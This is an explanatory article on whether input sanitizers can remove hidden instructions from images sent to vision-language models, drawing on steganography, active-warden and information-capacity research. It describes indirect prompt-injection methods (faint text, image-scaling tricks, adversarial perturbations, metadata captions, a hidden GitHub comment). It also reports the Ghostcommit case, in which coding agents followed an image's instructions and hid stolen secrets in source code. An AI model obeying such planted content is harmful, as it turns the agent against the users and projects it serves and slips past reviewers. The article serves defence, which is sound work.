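# Can input sanitizers reliably remove hidden instructions from images sent to AI models?

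## How an image can carry instructions to an AI model

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and responds with text or actions. People use these models to read receipts, describe photographs, check charts and operate computers from screenshots. Many of the images come from strangers, through web pages, email attachments or files in a shared code project, and any of them can contain an instruction meant for the model. A sanitizer is a processing step that alters every incoming image to destroy hidden instructions, whether or not anyone has detected one. The idea predates vision-language models. It comes from steganography, the practice of concealing that a message exists, where researchers have long studied how much a censor can destroy without ruining ordinary messages.

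### From file to answer

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of 3,072 by 2,048 pixels to a chat assistant. The file contains the compressed picture and metadata such as the camera, date, caption and orientation. A decoder converts the picture into a grid of about 18.9 million numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). The metadata are not passed on at this point unless the application reads them separately.

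Software then shrinks the picture to a size the model accepts, so the model receives a smaller version than the one the user saw. The size limit varies by model; this example uses 768 by 512 pixels. Each pixel of the smaller version replaces 16 pixels of the original. Its color is a weighted average of nearby original pixels or, with the crudest resizing method, a copy of a single one.

The next step cuts the small picture into square patches. If each patch is 16 by 16 pixels, there are 48 × 32 = 1,536 patches, each a list of 768 numbers. A neural network called the vision encoder turns every patch into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects what the patch shows and what surrounds it. In a common design, a small additional network converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for tokens, the pieces of text it works with. The language model then receives one sequence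 containing the operator's standing instructions, the user's question and the 1,536 image vectors, and produces its answer token by token. In an agent, a system that acts as well as answers, some of those tokens are commands that other software carries out.

Developers train vision encoders to represent written words because users want models that can read menus and invoices. A picture of a sentence therefore adds much of the same information to the model's input sequence as the typed sentence would. No step in this process extracts the words from the picture and labels them as a quotation.

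### Why a model may obey a picture

*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) explains that a language model receives its instructions and its data in the same stream of tokens and has no reliable way to tell them apart. Developers mark where the user's words begin and end, and they train models to give outside material less authority. Models are then less likely to obey instructions in that material, but the training does not rule this out, because it instills only a learned tendency that no separate mechanism enforces.

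Prompt injection is text or other input from an outsider that a model follows as if its user or operator had written it. Researchers call it indirect prompt injection when the outsider places the input in material the model will process later, such as a web page or an image.

A blanket rule against following instructions in images would block too many legitimate requests. Someone who photographs an assembly manual and asks for help with step four wants the model to use the manual's instructions, and a developer who shares a screenshot of a colleague's change requests wants the model to act on them. Wording alone doesn't show whether an instruction is an attack, either. Nakibly and Babo, who studied hidden text on the code-hosting site GitHub, point out that a project may tell its own AI agent to skip an item, which is configuration, while an outsider who tells the same agent to skip a security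 check is attacking it. They therefore count hidden text as an attack if it aims to turn somebody else's agent against the person or project that the agent serves. A sanitizer that works on pixels alone has no information about who wrote the text or whose agent will read it.

Yeo and Choi (2025), in *Multimodal Prompt Injection Attacks*, say the risk is greatest when software combines outside input with trusted instructions in the model's context. They asked eight commercial models to summarize web content in which they had planted other instructions. Only two of the models, GPT-4o and Claude 3, both from 2024, could take images. GPT-4o followed the instruction planted in the picture. Claude 3 was partly susceptible, which in their scoring meant that a model took up the planted request but withheld the forbidden content. This evidence is thin because Yeo and Choi had incomplete logs of their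 early runs and call their success rates indicative, and newer models have long since replaced both of these. The weakness has lasted into 2026, as the cases at the end of this section show.

### Where the instruction can sit

An image file can contain an instruction outside the visible pixels, for instance in a caption field. The vision encoder never receives this text, but it becomes dangerous when an application copies the caption into the model's prompt or an agent opens the file with its own tools. For example, a product photograph's description field could contain text telling a shopping assistant to recommend that product.

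Attackers can also exploit image resizing. Shrinking combines or discards pixels by a fixed rule, so an attacker can compute a large image that looks harmless and shows a readable instruction only after the software shrinks it. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, lists Gemini's web interface and Google Assistant on an Android phone among the products on which such attacks succeeded.

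The signal can also be in the pixels from the start but too weak for a person to notice. Letters that differ from their background by two or three brightness levels out of 256 look like blank paper to most people, but the difference is still present in the numbers that reach the encoder. *Пустая на вид картинка — полноценная команда для ИИ* (Antipov, 2026) reports on InkJect, a demonstration by the company DeepKeep in which an apparently empty picture could make a model create an extra administrator. An adversarial perturbation uses no letters. It is a small pixel change calculated to make a model respond as an attacker wants, and a person who notices it at all will probably take it for noise.

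Finally, the instruction may be in plain view, either as readable text in a screenshot or as a wordless picture, such as an arrow that leads an agent to press the button it points at. These instructions remain readable after any filtering that keeps the image readable, so they need separate treatment.

An instruction is hidden only in relation to a particular viewer. In July 2026 someone opened a bug report in the public repository of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line. Nakibly and Babo found that a maintainer viewing it on GitHub saw an ordinary complaint about special characters in a key. The raw text, which the project's AI agents receive, also contained a comment that GitHub never displays, with instructions for an agent to expose the project's access token. In their words, the maintainer and the agent "read two different documents". The same can happen with images.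 Faint letters that a model can read easily can be invisible to a user, and a legible sentence on page 40 of a scanned contract is hidden from anyone who stops reading at page 39. Any claim that an instruction is invisible therefore needs to specify the viewer, the screen and how closely the viewer is assumed to look.

### The prisoners and the warden

In 1983, the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described what became the standard setting for studying hidden messages, which *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) retells. Alice and Bob are in jail and want to plan an escape, but all their letters pass through the warden, Willie. If Willie detects an encrypted message, he will put them in solitary confinement, so they must hide their messages inside something that looks innocent. If they use a picture, it is called the cover image. Willie knows their method, so their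 safety depends entirely on a secret key they share.

Simmons had in mind a practical problem that was classified at the time. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities that would transmit information such as the number of missiles without revealing their location. Each side had to let some information through a channel and block everything else, which is also what the builder of a sanitizer has to do with photographs.

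A passive warden only monitors the traffic and raises an alarm when he finds something unauthorized. An active warden alters what passes through and tries to remove every possible covert message. Wartime censors did this when they deleted lovers' X's from letters, shifted the hands of watches in shipments and rephrased telegrams. Anderson and Petitcolas tell of one censor who changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" and drew the reply "is father dead or deceased?" The change kept the plain meaning but destroyed the code, and the reply revealed that the original wording had been coded.

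Here the attacker takes Alice's place as sender, the sanitizer is an active warden, and the model takes Bob's place as receiver. Unlike Bob, the model has no prior agreement or shared secret with the attacker, and it processes every image in the same fixed way.

This mostly favors the warden, Willie. Anderson and Petitcolas observe that if Alice can add some percentage of noise to a picture without spoiling it, then so can Willie. Alice is protected by a key that determines which pixels carry the message. Without it, Willie must add noise blindly, which reduces how much Alice can send but doesn't stop her entirely. An attacker who targets a vision-language model lacks this protection, because the message must take a form that the model reads unprompted. The defender can also run the same model on the same image and observe how the model interprets it, which Willie could never do with Bob.

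An attacker can rehearse against the model, or against a similar one, until the message gets through. He may need only a dozen words, and a model can often read damaged letters much as a human does, so a channel with very little capacity (the number of bits that reliably survive the sanitizer) may be enough. Willie puts his prisoners in solitary confinement the first time he detects a hidden message, whereas a sanitizer that silently cleans an image leaves the attacker free to try again.

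There is also a limit to how much the warden can distort the mail. Anderson and Petitcolas note that distorting it too heavily, without hard evidence of covert activity, might violate the prisoner's human rights. A sanitizer faces a similar limit because users complain when it makes their charts unreadable.

### Removing and detecting

Detecting hidden instructions and removing them are separate tasks. A detector flags suspicious images, and someone must then decide what to do with them. A sanitizer alters an image without reporting whether it contained an instruction. Its success can be measured as it is in copyright marking, which embeds ownership marks in pictures and recordings. Anderson and Petitcolas write that everyone may know such a mark is present, and that an attack succeeds only when it makes the mark useless. Similarly, a sanitizer has worked if the model no longer follows the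 instruction, even if a laboratory could still prove that the instruction had been there.

The main argument for removing hidden instructions, rather than trying to detect them, is that attacks are rare. Nakibly and Babo examined about 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments and found 43 attacks on other parties' agents, or one in 3.3 million items. At that rate, a detector that wrongly flags one harmless item in a thousand would raise about 3,300 false alarms for each real attack. Keyword matching had a related problem when they searched a month of GitHub text for 3,721 suspicious phrases. Of the 123 candidates left after filtering, 116 were false positives, many of them ordinary English that happened to match or people discussing prompt injection. These rates can't be assumed to hold for images, but attacks there are probably a small minority too.

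In the same study, Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks offline against five models. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them, but no model carried out any once the researchers had stripped out the undisplayed comments. Software can remove such comments without losing any displayed words because they have their own syntax. But stripping them on GitHub would also delete notes that projects use to coordinate their own agents, which made up two thirds of the AI-directed hidden text that the study found in issues, pull requests and comments.

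According to Anderson and Petitcolas, an active warden, who alters messages in transit to block hidden ones, can replace everything that might carry a hidden message with noise if he models the communication as well as the communicating parties do and the content separates cleanly from the redundancy around it. If the two do not separate, he can only reduce what gets through. In an image, only the metadata separates cleanly from the picture, because a message hidden in the pixels is stored in the same numbers as the picture itself.

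A sanitizer alters every image without checking for an attack, so it also slightly degrades all the harmless images in order to disrupt a rare malicious one. It doesn't record that an attack took place or signal when it fails to stop one. An operator who wants to know who is attacking needs a detector as well.

### Image files and coding assistants in 2026

The risk is greatest where a model can act. Coding agents read whole projects, edit files and often have access to passwords and keys. Outsiders can propose changes to many of those projects through pull requests. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) describes a proof of concept by the academic ASSET Research Group. The group's pull request added a harmless-looking PNG image and a configuration file that told coding agents to trust it. Later, during an unrelated routine task, the agent followed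 the instructions in the image, read sensitive files and wrote the secrets it found, in disguised form, into the project's source code. Human reviewers and automated scanners could both miss the theft.

To stay hidden, the instruction relied on reviewers' habit of reading the code and skipping the attached picture. Such an attack can use legible text, which a sanitizer tuned to erase faint pixels would leave intact.

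The group also found that whether secrets leaked depended more on the harness than on the model. The harness is the software around a model that determines which files to load and which conventions to trust. In the coding tools Cursor and Antigravity, Claude Sonnet read the image and copied the secrets into the source code. In Claude Code, Anthropic's own tool, the same model read the same convention but refused to follow it, stating that exfiltrating secrets was inappropriate. Every model the researchers tried in Claude Code refused.

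## Deciding what the sanitizer must remove and what it must keep

The goal "remove hidden instructions and keep the useful content" is too vague to test because it doesn't define how faint a mark must be to count as hidden, or which details of a picture count as useful. Network engineers faced a similar problem with internet traffic around 2000 and made it testable by going through the packet format field by field. Later network experiments also measured what happens when a sender learns the rules.

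### Making every receiver read the same packet

Data cross the internet in packets. Each packet starts with headers made up of fields with fixed meanings, such as the packet's length and the sender's and recipient's addresses. Many organizations run an intrusion detection system, software that watches this traffic for attacks without altering it. An attacker can evade the system by sending packets that it and the target computer interpret differently.

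Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, describe one such trick. The attacker sends two different letters for each position in a four-letter word, both with the same sequence number. Some computers keep the first letter and others keep the second. Without information about which kind of computer it is protecting, a monitor can't determine whether the word is "root", "nice" or one of the 14 mixtures of the two.

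Their remedy was a traffic normalizer, a device that intercepts incoming traffic and rewrites ambiguous packets so that the monitor and the target receive the same version. In this example, it could keep the first copy of each letter and overwrite any later copy that disagreed, without determining whether the sender was malicious. Images are similarly ambiguous when a user sees a full-size picture and the model receives a shrunken one.

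Handley and colleagues looked for the ambiguities by going through the headers one field at a time. For each field they listed the possible values, the ways an attacker could exploit them, a change that would stop the attack, and anything the change would break for legitimate users. This produced 73 normalizations for four internet protocols, and their program, norm, carried out 54. They chose to normalize everything they knew how to normalize correctly, even where they knew of no attack, because they expected to have missed some attacks.

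They also tested each rule by editing recorded traffic until it contained the anomaly in question, running it through norm and inspecting the output. Then they ran the output through norm again to confirm that a second pass changed nothing. They kept the files so they could repeat every test whenever they changed the program. On a recording of 100,000 ordinary packets, norm made 112,308 changes, mostly simple ones. It therefore altered harmless traffic constantly, as an image sanitizer alters harmless images, but it still processed about 101,000 packets per second on a PC that cost less than $1,000.

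### Counting the bits in one field

The header of the Internet Protocol (IP) contains one bit that the standard requires to be 0. Some devices may discard a packet in which it is 1 and others may not, so the bit is ambiguous. A sender can also use it as a covert channel by storing one bit of a secret message in every packet. A normalizer sets the bit to 0 in each packet, so the receiver sees 0 whatever the sender wrote. This eliminates a channel that could carry about a gigabyte per day at 100,000 packets per second. Legitimate users lose nothing, since the bit has no permitted use.

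Handley and colleagues preferred clearing the bit to discarding the packet. If a future standard gave the bit a meaning, clearing it would let connections continue without the new feature, whereas discarding the packets would cut them off. In *Inappropriate TCP Resets Considered Harmful*, Floyd (2002) objected that some firewalls took the harsher approach with the neighboring TCP header, breaking off connections when the opening packet had flags set in a reserved field.

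The time-to-live field is harder. Each router lowers its value by one and discards the packet when the value reaches zero, so that lost packets don't circulate forever. A sender could hide at most 8 bits in this 8-bit field. The normalizer raises any value below a chosen minimum to that minimum and leaves higher values alone. If the minimum is 32, for example, 224 of the 256 possible values still get through, and they can carry log₂ 224 ≈ 7.8 bits. The rule is meant to ensure that packets the monitor sees also reach the target, and it does, but it removes only about 0.2 covert bits per packet. Handley and colleagues state that stopping covert channels in header fields is not a normalizer's task.

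Rewriting every time-to-live value to the same number would remove all 8 bits. Lewandowski, Lucena and Chapin (2007) explain in *Analyzing Network-Aware Active Wardens in IPv6* why this is risky for the equivalent field in the newer version of the protocol. With a high number, packets caught in a routing loop can saturate the network, while a low number makes some legitimate packets expire before they arrive. Even raising only the low values breaks traceroute, a diagnostic program that maps a route by sending packets with low values. Handley and colleagues leave such trade-offs for each site to decide, based on its users, its performance needs and the attacks it expects.

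They also found an ambiguity that no rule could remove. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) lets a sender mark a point in the data as urgent. If the sender transmits "robot" and marks the "b", the receiving program gets either "robot" or "root", depending on its settings. Both readings are valid, and the normalizer has no information about the settings. A sanitizer has the same difficulty with a sentence in a screenshot that could be a command or a quotation.

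### Minimal requisite fidelity

A normalizer protects a monitor from confusion and may close covert channels as a side effect. In *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens*, Fisk, Fisk and colleagues (2003) made closing them the goal. They built an active warden into a network firewall and introduced minimal requisite fidelity, a level of signal quality "both acceptable to end users and destructive to covert communications". The warden degrades all traffic passing through it to this level. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2001), which developed the wardens, describes the method as "perturbing possible carriers".

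Under this definition, a sanitizer must destroy the hidden message and keep the image good enough for users, but there may be no level of image quality that does both. Clearing the reserved bit destroys the message and still satisfies users. But any image quality that lets a model read a printed sentence in a photograph for its user also lets it read a sentence written by an attacker.

Fisk and colleagues distinguish structured carriers from unstructured ones. A structured carrier has an objectively defined meaning. For example, published standards specify the fields of a TCP/IP header. An unstructured carrier, such as an image, has no such definition, so the quality it needs depends on human perception. A warden can add noise to an image, but noise in a header can break the connection, for instance by changing the recipient's address. However, the warden can tell from the standard which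 header bits are free to change, and so can be highly confident of eliminating certain channels completely. Fisk and colleagues therefore concentrated on TCP/IP, although images dominated research on information hiding at the time.

Lewandowski and colleagues wrote software that exploited covert channels in network protocols, as well as a warden that stopped them. They report that the warden made only changes that preserved a header's meaning, such as setting the padding bits in a TCP packet to zero. It kept no record of earlier packets and no map of the network, so it couldn't apply rules that depend on either. For example, choosing a safe replacement value for the hop-limit field in IPv6 requires a map, because the value depends on how far the packet still has to travel.

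The warden also did not change the packets' contents. Murdoch and Lewis (2005) write in *Embedding Covert Channels into TCP/IP* that an active warden can remove most, if not all, hidden messages at the TCP/IP level but will have difficulty removing them from JPEG images without damaging the images. A picture could therefore pass through such a firewall with its hidden message intact, even if the firewall had cleaned the packet headers.

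An image file can carry hidden instructions in its metadata or its pixels. The file format defines the metadata fields, so the sanitizer can be required to remove every caption and comment, and inspecting the output file can confirm that it did. Pixels have no comparable specification, so a requirement can only limit how often instructions hidden in them still work and how much the sanitizer may damage the image.

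### When senders learn the rules

IPv6 packets can include a list of addresses to pass through on the way, and a sender can disguise a message as these 128-bit addresses. Lewandowski and colleagues' warden first checks that every address starts with the bits 001, as all addresses permitted in this list do. An address made of random bits fails this check seven times out of eight, so the warden catches at least 87.5% of attempts by a sender who doesn't know about it. A sender who knows about the check can start each false address with 001 and use the other 125 bits for the message.

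The next checks compare the addresses with a map of the real network. If wardens at both ends of the connection do this, a sender who knows the map can only choose and order the addresses of real routers. With 16 routers, each address then carries log₂ 16 = 4 bits instead of 128, so the channel is much slower but still open. Lewandowski and colleagues had decided in advance that the warden could add at most 5% to the round-trip time of legitimate traffic, and they measured an increase of about 3%.

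*Countering Adaptive Network Covert Communication with Dynamic Wardens* (Mazurczyk, Wendzel and colleagues, 2018) tested a sender that searches for gaps in a filter's rules. The sender and receiver could use 50 hiding methods, and the filter, called a warden, had one rule to block each. The sender tried methods at random, and the receiver reported over a separate, unguarded link which ones had worked. With 95% of the rules permanently active, sending 400 hidden packets took only 1% longer than with no warden, because two or three methods remained open and the pair needed to find only one.

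Mazurczyk and colleagues then built a dynamic warden, which activates a random selection of its rules and replaces the selection every few seconds. With 40% of the rules active and a new selection every two seconds, the transfer took about 25% longer than under the fixed warden, even though fewer than half as many rules were active at a time. The sender kept losing methods that had just worked. A sender who stayed with one method would get 60% of the packets through and need 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67 times as long as without a warden.

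An adaptive warden also compares the traffic with some of its inactive rules and activates those that match. In *Adaptive Warden Strategy for Countering Network Covert Storage Channels*, Chourib, Wendzel and Mazurczyk (2021) simulated the transfer of 100 hidden packets. The transfer took 110 seconds with no warden, 141 with a fixed one, 216 with a dynamic one and 343 with an adaptive one. In their main experiments, processor load was nearly twice as high with the adaptive warden as with the dynamic one.

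The transfers still finished in all of these experiments. Changing the rules gave the defender time and made the sender transmit more packets, which a separate monitoring system might detect. That helps against a thief who needs hours to smuggle out a database, but much less against someone who only needs a model to obey an image once.

The experiments also favored the sender in some ways. He had perfect feedback and more hiding methods than the warden had active rules, while an attacker who faces a private sanitizer may get little feedback. But the result for the fixed warden is a reason not to define the requirement as a list of known attacks to block. A sanitizer could block 95% of the attacks on such a list and barely slow down an attacker who tries the rest.

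### How much detail three tasks need

A sanitized image can look poor to people as long as the AI model can still do its job, because the user can keep the original. The model's task also provides an objective standard of quality that images in general lack. If the model reads receipts, for example, testers can check whether it still reports the right total.

A photo classifier that labels pictures with categories such as "dog" and "bicycle" needs the least detail. It relies mainly on shapes, textures and colors, and often works on images only a few hundred pixels wide. The sanitizer can therefore blur away all small lettering, hidden or visible. If the classifier can output only labels from a fixed list, a successful attack can do no more than produce a wrong label.

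A receipt reader needs every digit and decimal point, because 12.50 without its point becomes 1250, but it can usually do without color. Receipts on thermal paper fade, so a sanitizer that erases everything close to the paper's brightness may also erase the total. A requirement can handle this with two thresholds. For example, print that differs from the paper by at least 40 of the 256 brightness levels must stay readable, and text that differs by 10 levels or fewer must become unreadable to the model. Letters that differ by two or three levels, like those in the first section, would then have to disappear. Between 10 and 40 levels, neither result is guaranteed, so users with badly faded receipts may have to type in the total.

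An agent that reads screenshots needs the most detail. It has to read small labels, see whether a box is checked and recognize that a grayed-out button is inactive, so the sanitizer can't erase all low-contrast text. Positions matter too, because the agent responds with coordinates for a click. If the sanitizer crops or shifts the picture by 20 pixels and no software corrects for it, the click may land on the wrong button. This agent is also the most dangerous of the three to deceive. Legible instructions on a web page survive any sanitizer that keeps the page readable, so the requirement should cover only adversarial perturbations and instructions below a stated size or contrast. It should also name another control to handle the rest.

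### A template for the requirement

The requirement needs five entries. The table gives them for the three tasks, but the figures are invented. A real operator would replace them after considering how bad an error or a successful attack would be.

| Entry | Photo classifier | Receipt reader | Agent reading screenshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted images | JPEG or PNG photographs | JPEG or PNG pictures of a single receipt | PNG screenshots taken by the agent's own software |
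| Details that must survive | Shape and main colors of the largest object | Digits, decimal points and currency signs at least 12 pixels high and 40 brightness levels from the paper | Labels, icons and the state of buttons and boxes, with positions accurate to 3 pixels |
| What the attacker knows | The model, but not the sanitizer's settings | The model and the sanitizer, with unlimited rehearsal | The model and the sanitizer, with unlimited rehearsal |
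| Tolerated attack success rate | 1 in 100 attempts produces the attacker's chosen label | 1 in 1,000 attempts changes the reported total or seller | 1 in 10,000 attempts causes an action the user didn't request |
| Tolerated loss of accuracy | 2 percentage points fewer correct labels | 0.2 points fewer correct totals | 0.5 points fewer completed tasks |

An image sanitizer can refuse any file that isn't a permitted type or that it can't decode, because every file has to pass through it. Handley and colleagues point out that a traffic normalizer can "fail closed" for the same reason, meaning that it stops traffic it can't process. A monitor that only watches traffic fails open, so traffic continues when the monitor is overwhelmed. The operator should limit the size and number of files the sanitizer accepts, because attackers can otherwise overload a device that fails closed and block legitimate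 users.

The entry on the attacker's knowledge should assume that the attacker knows more than the operator hopes. Someone who can submit images and see the model's answers may work out the settings by trial and error, as the sender in the warden experiments did. Assuming a less informed attacker is acceptable for the classifier in the table only because a wrong label does little harm.

An attack success rate means little unless we know how many attempts an attacker can make. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). At 0.1% per attempt, the chance is still about 10%. The operator should estimate how many images one attacker can submit, decide what overall risk is acceptable, and calculate the highest per-attempt success rate that stays within it.

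The rate also determines how large the test must be. To support a claim that fewer than 1 in 100 attempts succeed, with 95% confidence, a tester needs about 300 attempts with no successes. A limit of 1 in 1,000 requires about 3,000 attempts, and 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000. These numbers hold only if the test attacks are a fair sample of those the sanitizer will face. Blocking 30,000 copies of an old attack is almost no evidence that the sanitizer will stop a new one designed to get past it.

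To measure the loss of accuracy, the tester runs the same model on the same harmless images with and without the sanitizer and compares the results. An average over all images can hide a large loss in one group. If 2% of receipts are badly faded and the sanitizer makes a tenth of those unreadable, the overall loss is 0.2 percentage points, which just meets the limit in the table. The requirement should therefore set a separate limit for each group of images that the operator needs the model to read reliably, such as faded receipts or screenshots with small type.

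## Calculating how much hidden information can survive

Calculating how much hidden information must survive at a given image quality, before building a sanitizer, can help an operator avoid setting a requirement that no filter could meet. Information theory, the mathematics of how much a signal can carry, gives an exact answer for a simplified kind of picture. It shows that a filter that leaves such a picture usable also leaves room for thousands of hidden bits. But the theory assumes a receiver built to decode those bits, and a vision-language model is very different from such a receiver.

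### A game with two distortion budgets

*Information theoretic analysis of steganography* (O'Sullivan, Moulin and Ettinger, 1998) describes hiding information as a game between a sender and a warden. The sender changes a cover image to put a message into it, with a distortion of at most D₁. The warden then changes the result to destroy the message, with a distortion of at most D₂. The usual measure of distortion is the mean squared error, which is the squared difference in brightness at each pixel, averaged over the picture.

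The score of the game is the mutual information between what the sender transmits and what arrives, given the original cover. It measures how much seeing the altered image reduces the receiver's uncertainty about the transmitted one. The sender tries to raise this score and the warden tries to lower it. O'Sullivan and colleagues showed that the sender's best strategy corresponds to error-correcting coding and the warden's to data compression. This makes sense because a good lossy compressor keeps only what it needs to stay within the distortion limit and discards the rest, including any message stored there.

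The hiding capacity is the value of this game when both sides play optimally. O'Sullivan and Moulin (2003), in *Information-theoretic Analysis of Information Hiding*, proved that no sender can reliably transmit at a higher rate. They also found cases, including Gaussian covers and small distortions, in which the capacity is the same whether or not the receiver has the original image. A sanitizer therefore can't rely on the model's lack of the original image to limit how much hidden information survives.

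### The capacity formula

In *The Gaussian Watermarking Game*, Cohen and Lapidoth calculated the capacity for a cover whose pixels are drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with variance s². They measure brightness relative to the average, so a flat gray picture is all zeros. The sender and receiver choose their method first and share a secret key. The warden then learns the method, but not the key, and designs an attack against it.

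The capacity in bits per pixel is the largest value, over all permitted A, of

The calculation uses the formula ½ · log₂(1 + c·b / D₂), where c = 1 − D₂/A and b = D₁ − (A − s² − D₁)² / 4s².

A is the variance of the picture after the sender has hidden the message. The sender can choose A within limits, because he can use part of his distortion budget to strengthen the cover's own contrast. The rest of the budget, b, carries the message. If he uses the whole budget for the message, A equals s² + D₁ and b equals D₁. The warden multiplies every pixel's distance from the average by c, then adds Gaussian noise with variance c·D₂. Together, these two steps use exactly D₂.

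When both distortions are small compared with s², c is close to 1 and the formula reduces to ½ · log₂(1 + D₁/D₂), which depends only on the ratio of the two budgets. If the sender and warden have equal budgets, half a bit of hidden information per pixel can survive. If the warden's budget is ten times the sender's, that falls to about 0.07 bits.

Cohen and Lapidoth proved that this simpler expression is the exact capacity against a warden who can only add noise. For a Gaussian cover, it is higher than the true capacity, so adding noise is not the warden's best strategy. Shrinking the contrast uses some of his budget but weakens the message along with the picture, so the noise he can still add does more harm. The warden in their proof doesn't need to know the hiding method. He measures the image's contrast and sets c accordingly.

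The capacity reaches zero only when the warden's budget, D₂, is at least (s + √D₁)², the greatest variance the sender can give the picture. With that budget, the warden can replace any picture with flat gray.

The formula also gives an upper limit for other covers whose statistics are stable across the picture. Among such covers with a given variance, the independent Gaussian one has the highest capacity because its randomness helps the sender most. Cohen and Lapidoth's counterexample is a cover in which every pixel takes one of two values, as in a black-and-white scan. The warden can round each pixel to the nearer value, so the sender can only hide data by flipping whole pixels. If s² is 2,500 and both budgets are 6.5, the formula allows 0.5 bits per pixel, but this rounding leaves at most about 0.026.

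Real photographs lie in between. *A framework for evaluating the data-hiding capacity of image sources* calculates capacities for several statistical models of images, such as models of the wavelet coefficients that some compression formats use. It finds that the capacity depends on which model describes the picture.

### A worked example

Suppose a grayscale image has 1,024 by 1,024 pixels (1,048,576 in total) and a brightness variance of s² = 2,500, so a pixel typically differs from the average brightness by 50 levels. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses a distortion D in decibels as 10 · log₁₀(255²/D). If the sender keeps the PSNR at 40 dB, the distortion is D₁ ≈ 6.5, which is a typical change of about 2.5 levels per pixel.

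If the warden is allowed to degrade the picture to 30 dB, D₂ is about 65. Then c is about 0.974 and c·b/D₂ is about 0.097, which gives 0.067 bits per pixel, or 70,000 bits for the whole picture. The table gives results for other budgets.

| Warden's PSNR | D₂ | Bits left by the best warden | Bits left by adding noise only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 dB | 6.5 | 523,000 | 524,000 |
| 30 dB | 65 | 70,000 | 72,000 |
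| 20 dB | 650 | 5,600 | 7,500 |
| 15 dB | 2,056 | 450 | 2,400 |
| 13.7 dB | 2,760 | 0 | 1,800 |

A 60-character instruction takes 480 bits at 8 bits per character, without compression. At an image fidelity of 20 dB, the picture is visibly spoiled but can still carry up to eleven such instructions. To lower the limit to less than one instruction, the sanitizer has to reduce fidelity to about 15 dB, which means cutting the contrast to about a fifth and adding noise roughly twice as strong as what remains of the picture. Replacing the picture with a plain gray rectangle would give 13.7 dB.

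The sender is limited to 40 dB because somebody might notice a larger change, but often nobody will. Wang and Moulin (2007) point out in *Perfectly Secure Steganography* that a limit on the sender's distortion would not matter if he could freely choose any cover. An attacker who uploads his own picture has that freedom, since the viewer has no original to compare it with. If he can distort the picture to 30 dB instead of 40, almost 55,000 bits get past the 20 dB warden instead of 5,600.

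The results so far hold if both budgets apply to every image. Cohen and Lapidoth also examined budgets that apply only on average, and found that the capacity falls to zero. Their warden replaces some images at random with flat gray and passes on the rest unchanged. With an average budget of 65, he can blank about 2.4% of the images. The capacity is zero because it counts only transmission whose error rate can be made as small as desired, and no code can bring the error rate below a fixed level against this warden.

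This warden leaves more than 97% of the attacker's images intact, so a capacity of zero doesn't imply a low attack success rate. An operator who sets an image-quality limit should apply it to each image, because a limit on the average would permit a sanitizer that ruins a few images and leaves the rest unchanged.

### Where squared error misleads

Squared error compares the numbers in two pictures position by position. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel changes nearly every number, though hardly anyone will notice. If neighboring pixels have a correlation of 0.95 and s² is 2,500, the squared error is 250, or about 24 dB. If the pixels were independent, as in the Gaussian model, the error would be 5,000, or 11 dB, which is worse than wiping the picture. Cropping a few rows from the top has a similar effect on everything below them.

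The warden can shift or crop the image slightly, which barely changes how it looks to the user but disrupts any hidden code that depends on exact pixel positions. He can therefore do more damage than the table suggests for the same loss of visible quality. But a receiver with a key can try different alignments until the code lines up again, and written words remain readable after a small shift.

Squared error also gives too little weight to small marks. In a million-pixel image, sixty letters that each cover 30 pixels and differ from the background by three levels add a distortion of only 0.015, or about 66 dB. The letters can spell out a complete instruction while using a tiny fraction of the sender's 40 dB budget. The average error is therefore almost useless for telling whether a filter has erased them.

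The most important assumption is that the receiver has the secret key and a decoder built for the scheme. In Cohen and Lapidoth's scheme, the key generates an enormous codebook of random patterns, sorted into one bin for each possible message. The sender looks in the bin for his message, picks the pattern that best matches the cover and blends it in. The receiver compares what he gets with every pattern in the codebook and reports the bin of the closest one. He can't do this without the key, because he wouldn't have the codebook. The table therefore gives the amount of information that could reach a purpose-built decoder, and a vision-language model can use far less of it.

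### Senders with a shared key

Hopper, Langford and von Ahn proved in *Provably Secure Steganography* that two parties with a shared key can communicate past an active warden if there are limits on what he may change. A rule lists the altered versions that the warden may substitute for each item Alice might send. For example, he might be allowed to change at most 1% of the bits.

Suppose each item is an image. For every bit of the message, Alice and Bob use their key to generate the same two ordinary-looking images, one for 0 and the other for 1. Alice sends the image that matches her bit. The warden alters it within the limits of the rule, so Bob can check which of the two images the result could have come from. He can misread the bit only if the result could also have come from the other image. Hopper and colleagues call the highest probability of this δ. If Alice sends n images for every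 bit, the probability of an error in that bit falls to δⁿ.

With δ = 0.1 and n = 6, a 480-bit message takes 2,880 images and arrives with an error probability below 0.05%, as long as nobody breaks the cryptography. Hopper and colleagues call the scheme impractical and offer it as a proof that robust hiding is possible. They assume that Alice and Bob can draw perfect random samples of ordinary traffic, and warn that a real warden would exploit any flaw in the sampling. In a later paper of the same title, Hopper, von Ahn and Langford show that secure steganography is impossible without the ability to sample in this way.

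Their proof depends on the limit on the warden. Without it, he could replace every image with a new one of the same general kind, which would destroy everything hidden in the original. Sanitizers that rebuild a picture with a generative model, a method called purification, do this partially. They can't replace the picture completely, because a user who sends a photograph of a receipt wants an answer about that receipt.

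### Senders without a key

An attacker who targets somebody else's model normally shares no key with it. For channels without a shared key, Li and Craver (2011) proved in *A square-root law for active wardens* that the number of errors the warden needs to disrupt the message grows no faster than the square root of the cover's length. If a thousand errors are enough in a cover of a million symbols, then about ten thousand are enough in one of a hundred million, and the share of symbols the warden has to change falls from 0.1% to 0.01%. A message of fixed length, even a short one, therefore becomes more fragile when it is spread over a larger cover.

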